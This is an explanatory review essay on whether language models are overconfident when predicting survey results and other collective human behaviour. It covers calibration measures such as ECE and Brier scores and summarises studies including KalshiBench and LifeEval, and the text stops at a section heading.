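# Do language models overestimate how well they predict collective human behaviour, and how should that be measured?

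## Predicting groups of people, and what it means to be overconfident about it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to use these models to predict what groups of people think and do, such as how a country would answer a survey question or whether a campaign message would change anyone's behaviour. Running the survey or experiment costs money and takes time, while a model produces a prediction in seconds. How much to rely on these predictions depends on how often they are right and whether the model's stated confidence reflects that. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy.

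Suppose a researcher asks a model what share of a country's adults agree with some statement. The model predicts 62% and gives an 85% probability that this prediction is within five percentage points of the true share, which would put the true share between 57% and 67%. A survey then finds 71%. The prediction was nine points off, but that alone does not show that 85% was too high, because a model that is right 85% of the time still misses about one time in seven. Only a series of predictions can show overconfidence, and even then the survey figures have some noise of their own.

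### Tasks whose answer is a fact about a group

In a collective-behaviour task, the correct answer is a fact about a group of people, such as a share, an average, a distribution of answers or the average effect of an intervention. The human benchmark is the survey, experiment or record of behaviour that supplies the correct answer. These tasks come in four common forms.

In the opening example, the model predicts how a group's answers to a survey question are split. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of this kind, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, in one format and tests how well 45 models predict the split for a described group. A model scores 100 for a perfect match and 0 if it does no better than predicting an even split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Sometimes the model predicts a single national percentage, as in *Large language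 models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), which covers 125 countries.

A second form of prediction is estimating a society's average judgement of an act. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) combined 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Four models estimated the average rating that people in each of 90 societies had given each scenario, on a scale from -2.5 to +2.5.

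Models can also be used to predict the average effect of an intervention, which is people's average response after seeing a message minus their average response without it. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate the responses of 59,508 participants in an experiment with 11 climate interventions in 62 countries. The simulated responses were about as close to the real ones as those of two standard regression methods, but the models missed the effects of the interventions by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. This can happen because errors in the two averages can cancel or add up. A simulation that is ten points too high both with and without the message gets the effect exactly right, while one that is three points too high with it and three too low without it gets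 the effect wrong by six. Predicting responses well is therefore no proof that a model can predict effects well, though newer models may well do better than these three, which were all small and cheap.

The remaining form is an event that many people decide together, such as a vote. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Only 24 questions concerned elections and the largest group concerned sport, so the overall result is only indirect evidence about collective behaviour. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) covers a case between a vote and a survey. It uses exit polls to check models' predictions of how favourably voters saw the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election.

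Predicting one person's choice is a different task from predicting a national share. If 62% of adults agree with the statement and a model has no other information about Maria, it should predict that she agrees, with 62% confidence. When the model predicts the national share, 62% is the prediction, and the model could have any level of confidence in it. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a test of individual predictions, which compares the probability a model assigns to each option with the option the person chose. A model could do well on this test even if its confidence in its national estimate were a poor guide to that estimate's accuracy.

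The difference matters most when researchers build a group out of simulated individuals. According to *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a model that plays one respondent at a time is strongly biased towards the most probable answer, often with little or no variation between runs. If a country splits 62 to 38 on a question, a hundred simulated adults might all give the same answer, making the predicted share 100%.

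### Ways of reading a model's confidence

The 85% in the opening task is a stated confidence, meaning the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. Stated confidence is easy to collect and works with any model, but it is rather coarse. On one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of five. The question also needs careful wording, because a percentage can mean either the probability that an event will happen or the model's confidence in that probability. The prompts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) request the probability first and then the confidence, on a separate scale.

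Token probability is the probability a model assigns internally to an answer's text. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on, and rescale them to sum to one. In a variant, the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "True". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares this variant with stated percentages and with verbal expressions of confidence.

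Token probability is hard to use as a measure of confidence in the opening task. The probability of the text "62" is the probability of writing that exact number, so a researcher who wants the chance of being within five points would have to add up the probabilities of everything from 57 to 67. Reasoning also distorts the measure because, as Michael and colleagues point out, once a model has written that the answer must be C, the probability of C in the final line is bound to be high. In survey research, token probabilities are often used to predict shares of people instead of to measure confidence. Hu and colleagues do this for models without chat training, treating the probability of each option as the predicted share of people choosing it. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tests this interpretation against real surveys and finds errors of 1.9 to 23.5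 points on six questions. A probability of 0.62 on "agree" could therefore be a good or poor estimate of the share who agree, or not an estimate of a share at all.

It is not settled whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better guide to accuracy. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters as finding stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Michael and colleagues found the two about equally well calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence often slightly better, though the reasoning problem makes their token figures hard to trust.

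Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) includes a version with three samples per question. A model that answers 61%, 62% and 64% looks surer than one that answers 40%, 62% and 75%. But a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, and the bias towards the most probable answer makes that a concern here. Eriksson and colleagues also queried each model five times per scenario and society, but only to average the answers into a steadier estimate.

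The opening task fixes the margin at five points and has the model state its confidence. With a prediction interval, the researcher fixes the confidence, for example at 90%, and the model gives a range, such as "between 52% and 72%". The model can express more uncertainty by giving a wider range. The test is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value.

The most complete way to measure a respondent's belief is to ask for a belief distribution, which divides 100% probability among all the possible answers. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, had 82 students do this for their own scores on ten-question quizzes, with a slider for each score from 0 to 10. Each distribution earned, in dollars, 1 plus twice the probability placed on the actual score, minus the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. Students maximise their expected earnings under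 this rule by reporting exactly what they believe. A model could spread its probability over bands such as 55–60% and 60–65%. If the model can produce a coherent distribution, the researcher could use that one answer to calculate the best estimate, the chance that it is within five points of the result, and a 90% interval.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy separate three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". One of them, overestimation, is thinking you did better than you did. Their example is a student who believes he got five questions out of ten right when he got three. Suppose the model in the opening task makes 100 such predictions and gives each an 85% chance of being within five points. Those probabilities imply that about 85 predictions will be that close. If only 60 are, the model has overestimated its score by 25.

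Overplacement is thinking one did better than others when one did not. Moore and Healy measure it as

$$(E[X_i]-E[X_j])-(x_i-x_j)$$

where the first bracket holds the lead a person expects to have over someone else, and the second holds the real lead. If the model expects 85 hits for itself and 65 for a panel of pollsters, and the results are 60 and 55, it expected a lead of 20, had a lead of 5, and has overplaced itself by 15. Xu and colleagues attempted something similar by having models take on roles. Confidence went up for an "expert" and down for a "layman", while the accuracy of the answers stayed much the same. This looks like a stereotype about experts. It does not tell us how a model ranks itself against actual pollsters, because the "others" were the same model in a different role.

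Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is correct, which means that one's belief distribution is too narrow. In the classic studies, people give 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, and Moore and Healy report that those intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. The model in the opening task is overprecise if the true share falls within its five-point margin on clearly fewer than 85% of such questions.

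When a researcher asks for confidence in one answer at a time, being too sure of the answer is the same thing as overestimating one's chance of success. This overlap is a known flaw of the method. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation in people had used this item-by-item design. Michael and colleagues used it with language models and acknowledge the confound.

A researcher can separate the two errors by asking the model about a whole set of its answers. Suppose that after 100 survey predictions the model estimates that about 40 were within five points, and that the number is almost certainly between 35 and 45. If the true number is 60, the model has underestimated its score and is overprecise about it. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) describes a person who is sure of having scored below 60% and come last in the class, when the real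 mark was 75% and about average. That person shows underestimation, underplacement and overprecision at once.

### The overconfidence gap, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results: of the predictions given 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. The simplest measure of a failure of calibration is the overconfidence gap,

$$\text{gap}=\text{average confidence}-\text{average accuracy}$$

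If a model makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and gets six right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.90 - 0.60 = +0.30. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

The gap can hide errors that cancel. Add ten more predictions at 50% confidence, of which eight are right. Average confidence over all twenty is now 70%, average accuracy is also 70%, and the gap is zero, although the model was badly wrong about its chances in both halves. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy, without regard to direction:

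$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of predictions. Both bins in the example are off by 0.30, so the ECE is 0.30. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a high ECE alone is not evidence of overconfidence.

The Brier score works on each prediction separately, and lower is better:

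$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The outcome *y* is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not, and *p* is the probability the model gave. In the original ten predictions, each of the six hits scores (0.9 - 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four misses scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. If the model had given 60% every time, its gap and ECE would both be zero, but its Brier score would only drop to 0.24. The score also improves when a model gives higher probabilities to its hits than to its misses, which a constant 60% does not do.

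All this depends on knowing what *p* refers to. Under Nel's prompt, a model gives a yes-or-no answer and then the probability that the answer is "yes", so a confident "no" should come with a number near 0. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions, yet it must have answered "no" at least 76 times to reach its accuracy of 65.3%, because 60% of the questions resolved "no". The number was most likely its confidence in whichever answer it gave. A formula that treats the number as the probability of "yes" then counts a confident and correct "no" as a serious error.

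### Three views

Researchers seem to disagree about what such measurements show. One view is that language models are generally overconfident, and that there is no reason to expect predictions about groups to be an exception. Another is that the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how hard the task is, so a model may be overconfident on some questions about groups and underconfident on others. A third is that hardly anyone has tested the matter, because studies of group prediction mostly measure a model's error without measuring its confidence, while studies of confidence mostly use quizzes, exams and other questions unrelated to groups.

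## The view that models are overconfident as a rule

The case for general overconfidence is that researchers have found the error in tasks with little in common, and that the usual explanation for it does not depend on the subject of the question. If both points hold, models should also be overconfident when they predict how groups of people behave. But most of the evidence comes from other kinds of prediction, so the case depends heavily on how well that evidence applies to group behaviour.

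### Reasoning problems and programming tasks

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. The researchers used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning problems that models were unlikely to have seen in training, then asked five models for an answer and the probability that it was right. All five overestimated that probability, by about 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and about 60 for GPT-3.5. Their stated confidence was similar, although some were far more accurate than others. People who answered a sample of the same problems got 66% right and on average estimated their chance of being right at 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as these people but far more overconfident.

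*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model's average estimate was higher than the share of tasks it solved. More capable GPT and Llama models were no less overconfident than weaker ones, but in the Claude family overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose.

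In a second experiment, a model could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose jobs so that the model could do half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. After eight jobs, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had become much choosier and so earned more. Models also repeatedly estimated their chances of success during longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

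These results concern computer programs and logic problems rather than collective human behaviour. They are useful mainly because they show the same error on very different material, which makes a shared cause more likely. The Claude trend is a reason not to call the error permanent.

### Forecasts of elections, awards and matches

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, is closer to collective behaviour because some of its 300 questions are about elections. All 300 resolved in October and November 2025, after the five models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. The prompt told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant. The overconfidence gaps below are calculated from Nel's figures.

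| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Reported ECE | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 | 0.120 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 | 0.284 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 | 0.298 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 | 0.395 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 | 0.297 | 32.4% |

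All five gaps are positive. Claude's could be due to chance, since the margin of error on 300 questions is about five points, but the other four are too large for that. The last column is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model should be wrong less than one time in ten when it is more than 90% confident, and these models were wrong between one time in seven and one time in three.

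The ECE figures are much less trustworthy, because Nel apparently scored GPT-5.2's confidence in its own answer as the probability of "yes". DeepSeek answered "yes" only 96 times but gave a number of 50 or more 257 times, so it too was probably giving confidence in its own answer on many questions. Of the questions on which GPT-5.2 was over 90% confident, 33.7% resolved "yes", and the same mistake led the paper to report this as the share GPT-5.2 got right. A rough recalculation from Nel's separate error rates at high confidence puts GPT-5.2's ECE at about 0.15. GPT-5.2 is still overconfident, but no longer far more so than the other models.

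The same problem affects Nel's finding that only Claude beat the base rate. Forecasting the base rate, a 40% chance of "yes", on every question gives a Brier score of 0.24. GPT-5.2's reported score is 0.433, but on the corrected reading it is about 0.25, almost the same as the base rate's.

Elections are the only category that is clearly about collective behaviour. Some of the politics or entertainment questions may also depend on what large numbers of people do, but Nel does not separate them out. Nel reports results by category only for Claude Opus 4.5, and leaves out the 55 politics questions. On the 24 election questions, Claude was right 75% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.172. Only five of the 24 resolved "yes", so answering "no" every time would have been right 79% of the time, and a constant forecast of 21% would have had a slightly better Brier score of 0.165. Nel gives no average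 confidence or ECE for elections, so we cannot tell from KalshiBench whether Claude was overconfident about them.

Newer models may no longer have this problem. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested two older Qwen models and several Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the successor to the Opus 4.5 that Nel used. They drew 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked only for a probability, so there is no confusion about what the number means. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after the end of June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. All four did slightly better than the base rate without access to any news.

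The newer Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, and Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though its training data ran past the date when some of the questions resolved. Li and colleagues found that poor calibration accounted for 0.012 of Opus's Brier score of 0.193, a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the stated probability and how often the event happened. They do not report the direction of the gap, so it could be overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. They give Brier scores for their 64 politics questions but no separate calibration figure.

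*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports another test, in which four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration. This is indirect evidence at best, because a football result is not a fact about a population. Still, if language models were inherently overconfident, models that make similar predictions should be closer in calibration than these were.

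The Academy Awards are a better example of collective behaviour, because Academy members vote on them. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra predict nine of the 2024 awards and then estimate how many predictions would turn out right. They ran each model 15 times and gave the same task to 106 people. On average, Gemini got 6.13 right and estimated 6.13, ChatGPT got 5.20 right and estimated 5.83, and the human participants got 3.65 right and estimated 4.29. With only 15 runs, ChatGPT's overestimate could be due to chance, but relative to its spread it was at least as large as the human one.

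The test is small because all those runs concern the same nine votes, and a model that guessed the favourites correctly would look well calibrated that year. But it directly compares confidence with accuracy on a collective decision, and it gives little support to the view that models are overconfident as a rule.

Cash and colleagues also tested predictions of American football games over ten weeks. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 66.4% of the time, close to its predicted accuracy of 67.1%. Bard, as Gemini was then called, was right 56.7% of the time against a predicted 65.7%, which is borderline evidence of overconfidence. The human participants were slightly underconfident. Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University summary, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes both people and models as generally overconfident across the whole set of tasks, which obscures how well ChatGPT did on football and Gemini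 on the awards.

### Predicting individual readers' reactions

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) studied human behaviour directly, one person at a time. Registered readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers showed a model at least three of a reader's past reactions, had it predict the next one, and used token probability to measure its confidence. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 readers.

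Ministral 3 8B, a small model with publicly available weights, was right 53.6% of the time, but its average confidence was about 74%, a gap of 20 points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.200, and the two figures can match only if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence. It was about as confident when it was wrong (72.0%) as when it was right (74.9%), so its confidence was almost no help in identifying mistakes.

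A much simpler method, which used only the share of likes among each reader's past reactions, did better, with 59.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064. Answering "like" every time would have been slightly more accurate, since 61% of all reactions in the data were likes. The smaller Ministral 3 3B was less accurate than the 8B model, at 49.1%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.165.

The 8B model's probabilities were on the wrong scale, but they contained some information about readers' tastes. Given a random liked comment and a random disliked one, the model assigned the liked one a higher probability of a like 59% of the time, compared with 55% for the simple method.

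Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a specific task, largely fixed this. Schwager and colleagues trained the 8B model on 57,185 reactions from other readers of the site. Accuracy rose to 75.8% and ECE fell to 0.006. The model's confidence now averaged 78.3% when it was correct and 66.2% when it was wrong. None of the test readers appeared in the training data, but they used the same site during the same years. The result therefore does not show that the model would stay calibrated on another site or in another country.

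This is strong evidence of overconfidence about human behaviour, but the models were predicting what individuals would do. The researchers did not test collective behaviour, which they could have done by adding up the predictions for everyone who reacted to a comment and comparing the total with the real share of likes. The overconfidence result also comes from only two small models in one family. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time without fine-tuning, but the researchers could not get its token probabilities and did not ask it to state its confidence.

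### Why the error might extend to groups

The usual explanation is that models learn how people express certainty but not how often they themselves are right. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model's stated confidence is just more text. A model trained on the writing of many confident experts can produce "I'm 90% sure" where an expert would, but nothing in that writing recorded how the model's own answers turned out. Theirs is a position paper from a company building an alternative to language models, so it should count as a statement of the idea and not as evidence for it.

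Some experimental evidence supports this. The role-playing result from Xu and colleagues is what one would expect if the stated number reflects how an expert or a layman talks. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models answered 2,487 questions from American medical exams and stated confidences above 80%, in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. Their token probabilities were also high, but more often above 80% for correct answers than for wrong ones. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about the models' accuracy that the stated confidences did not reflect.

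The clearest example is a drawing game in Cash and colleagues' study. Models and people guessed what each of 20 quick sketches showed. They estimated their score before and after the main round, without being told during the round whether their guesses were right.

| Participant | Average score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
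| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |

People's estimates became slightly more realistic after playing, while both models' estimates became less so. Gemini's rose by more than four after a round in which it recognised about one sketch in 20. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast about the study, Oppenheimer suggests that people use how easy or hard a question felt, and that models seem to lack this signal.

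The view that models are overconfident as a rule is incomplete, because ChatGPT-4's confidence in individual guesses was quite informative. It was usually more confident about the sketches it got right, and it was about as good as people at telling its correct guesses from its wrong ones. But it greatly overestimated how many it would get right in total. Someone using a model to predict survey results might therefore find its confidence useful for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be right, even when the percentages are far too high.

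Models may also be overconfident because they copy human overconfidence, but this does not explain the size of the error. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people overestimated their own accuracy by four points, while the models overestimated theirs by at least 20. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model cannot detect gaps in its training data. A person who sees the name of a Roman emperor in a question may realise that she knows little Roman history and lower her confidence, whereas a model gives the answer that best fits its training data.

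Nel adds that human raters may have rewarded confident-sounding answers when companies trained their chat models. KalshiBench does not test this, but it is plausible and would help explain why companies' models differ. Claude had the smallest gap in KalshiBench, the Claude models improved with capability in Barkan and colleagues' programming tests, and Bittel reports that Claude Sonnet was less overconfident than the other chatbots in Cash and colleagues' study. If training choices produce these differences, overconfidence is common but not inevitable.

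The Luxembourgish result needs a broader explanation, because it concerns token probabilities, which a model can't copy from people as it can copy expressions of certainty. Ministral lacked data on how readers of that site react, and its calibration error almost disappeared after training on tens of thousands of real reactions. The common cause may be missing feedback, since a model becomes calibrated on a task when its training includes the outcomes of that task.

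This explanation is the best reason to expect models to be overconfident about groups, because it should also apply to questions like "What share of Brazilians agree?" Models are trained on a great deal of confident writing about what the public thinks, but in ordinary training they rarely, if ever, predict a particular survey's result, assign a confidence to the prediction and then receive the actual result.

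But the explanation covers only where the confidence comes from. Whether it is too high also depends on how often the model is right, and a model that routinely assigns 85% confidence may be right more than 85% of the time.

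## The view that overconfidence depends on how hard the task is

A model that is 85% confident on every task is overconfident where it gets 60% right and underconfident where it gets 95% right. Whether it seems "systematically overconfident" therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. Psychologists have long found that people are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. If language models show the same effect, their overconfidence in predicting group behaviour will depend on how hard those predictions are for them.

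### Six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. They preregistered their analysis plan. The models were overconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 88% and a mean accuracy of 79%, but the gap varied a great deal between sets. The table averages the results the researchers report for each model.

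| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96.2% | 91.0% | -5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | -12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is correct | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

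Weighted by the number of questions in each set, these figures average 81% for confidence and 72% for accuracy. Both are lower than the paper's overall averages, but the gap between them is the same nine points. On the two easiest sets, every model was underconfident except Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was slightly overconfident on both.

The logic puzzles are the most informative set because they were easy for some models and very hard for others. Four models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got 29% to 45%. All seven weaker models were overconfident, by 26 to 55 points. Of the four stronger models, three were within five points of perfect calibration, and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15 points. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed any that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form, but gaps of 26 points or more are too large to be due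 to chance.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar pattern in programming. Its title refers to the claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated their performance, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or underconfident. This pattern may not hold generally, since more capable GPT and Llama models were no less overconfident on the programming tasks that Barkan and colleagues used.

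Difficulty does not explain everything in the table either. The models were more accurate on reading comprehension than on trivia, yet they were ten points less confident about it. In HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers and the model only had to say how likely each one was to be correct. About half were deliberately false, so the accuracy figure is the same for every model and does not measure how hard the task was. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average 96% chance of being correct, while o3 gave them 54%. Michael and colleagues also call their comparison of hard and easy sets post hoc, meaning they decided on it after the fact.

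### LifeEval

Reading passages and logic puzzles differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a single task. The model might be told that an American man has lived at least 25 years. It then guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

The researchers don't need to wait for anyone to die, because US life tables give the true probability. If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, its chance of being right is

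$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a man who has reached 25 lives to age *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that he then dies at that age. For a guess of 78 with a margin of five years, the sum runs from 73 to 83.

The models were badly overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

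The averages hide a large difference between two kinds of model. The five that their makers market as reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, so they were almost perfectly calibrated overall. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed sensible ages and differed mainly in how well they judged their chances of being right.

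Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grew as the task got harder. On their scale, a slope near 0 means confidence follows the true chance closely, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes as the task gets harder. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1 and an average confidence of 80%, so it was about as sure of being within one year as of being within 20.

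Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it found such evidence in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose average confidence was within two points of its accuracy. Reasoning models are not always well calibrated, since Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 39 points on the logic puzzles and GPT-5.2 was overconfident on KalshiBench.

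LifeEval is closer to group prediction than the other five sets because its correct probabilities are facts about a population. But those facts concern lifespans rather than behaviour, and the uncertainty is of a different kind. A model with perfect life tables could not predict when a particular man will die, but it could calculate exactly how often a guess will be within five years. The share of a country that agrees with a statement is a single number, and a model's uncertainty about it comes from missing information. A model could therefore estimate accurately how much lifespans vary and still be unable to estimate the error in its prediction of public opinion.

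The role of the margin does carry over to survey predictions, because a wider margin makes the task easier. A model that predicts 62% agreement might be overconfident about being within two points of the survey result and underconfident about being within 15.

### How noise alone can produce the effect

The hard-easy effect can occur without any bias towards confidence. Suppose a model's average confidence on a test always equals 0.4 + 0.5 × its accuracy.

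| Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.875 | -0.075 |

This model's confidence rises with its accuracy, but only half as fast. It is overconfident on tests where it scores below 80% and underconfident on tests where it scores above 80%.

Moore and Healy explain why a sensible person might behave this way. Someone who has just taken a test has an expectation from before the test and a rough impression of how it went. Because the impression could be mistaken, the best estimate of the score lies somewhere between the two:

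$$\text{estimate}=\alpha m+(1-\alpha)y$$

*m* is the prior expectation, *y* is the impression and *α* is the weight on *m*. The weight is larger when impressions are less reliable. Setting *m* to 0.8 and *α* to one half gives the formula in the example, provided impressions are right on average. The person's estimate is too high after an unexpectedly hard test and too low after an unexpectedly easy one, even though they have used the available information correctly.

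The effect can even appear in someone with perfect calibration. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example in which a test-taker's true ability and confidence are both 75% on each of four tests. By luck, the observed scores are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The test-taker looks underconfident on the two tests that seem easy because the scores were 80%, and overconfident on the two that seem hard because the scores were 70%, although all four were equally hard.

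Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves a more general version. If *d* is the share of correct answers on a test and *f* is average confidence, the relationship between accuracy and overconfidence across tests is

$$\text{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\text{cov}(d,f)-\text{var}(d)$$

The hard-easy effect is a negative correlation between overconfidence and accuracy across tests. The correlation is always negative when confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. Merkle shows that the effect appears in almost any realistic experiment, whether the judge is excellent or terrible. Finding it in language models is therefore not evidence that they share a psychological bias with people.

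The ends of the confidence scale add to the hard-easy effect. A person who gets every answer right cannot be overconfident. On a question with two options, confidence in the chosen answer should never fall below 50%, so a person who is only guessing cannot be underconfident. Juslin and colleagues reviewed experiments that used two-option questions and found that the effect almost disappeared once they controlled for the ends of the scale and for luck in the scores.

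Luck in the scores cannot explain the LifeEval result, because the life tables give the exact chance of being right. Between the one-year and the 20-year margin, that chance rose by 82 points while the models' confidence rose by only 46. The prompt also stated the margin, so the models had better information about difficulty than a student with a vague impression of a test. The reasoning models mostly used this information, but Claude Haiku 3 ignored it. For the chat models at least, the failure to adjust confidence to the difficulty of the task looks real.

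### Confidence that does not follow difficulty

Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the people in Moore and Healy's experiment. The original quiz questions were not available, so they used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When Claude gave an answer and a confidence together, it got 90% of the high school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On expert physics, its accuracy fell to 29% and its ECE rose to 0.56.

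In a smaller test, GPT-4o's confidence even rose on the harder questions. It answered 100 factual questions from each of two collections. It got 74% right on the easier collection, with an average confidence of 77%, and 31% right on the harder one, with an average confidence of 87%.

Confidence can also change when the difficulty stays the same. Besides the "expert" and "layman" roles, Xu and colleagues had models answer as people of different ages, races and genders. Accuracy barely changed, but Llama and Claude became underconfident in these roles, and were less confident when answering as a woman than as a man. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less across roles. This matters when researchers ask a model to answer as members of a group, because its confidence might reflect a stereotype.

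*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some incorrect answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. Difficulty cannot explain this result, the effect of roles, or the difference between chat and reasoning models on LifeEval. The size and direction of the gap do depend on the task, but the task is only part of the explanation.

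### What an average gap depends on

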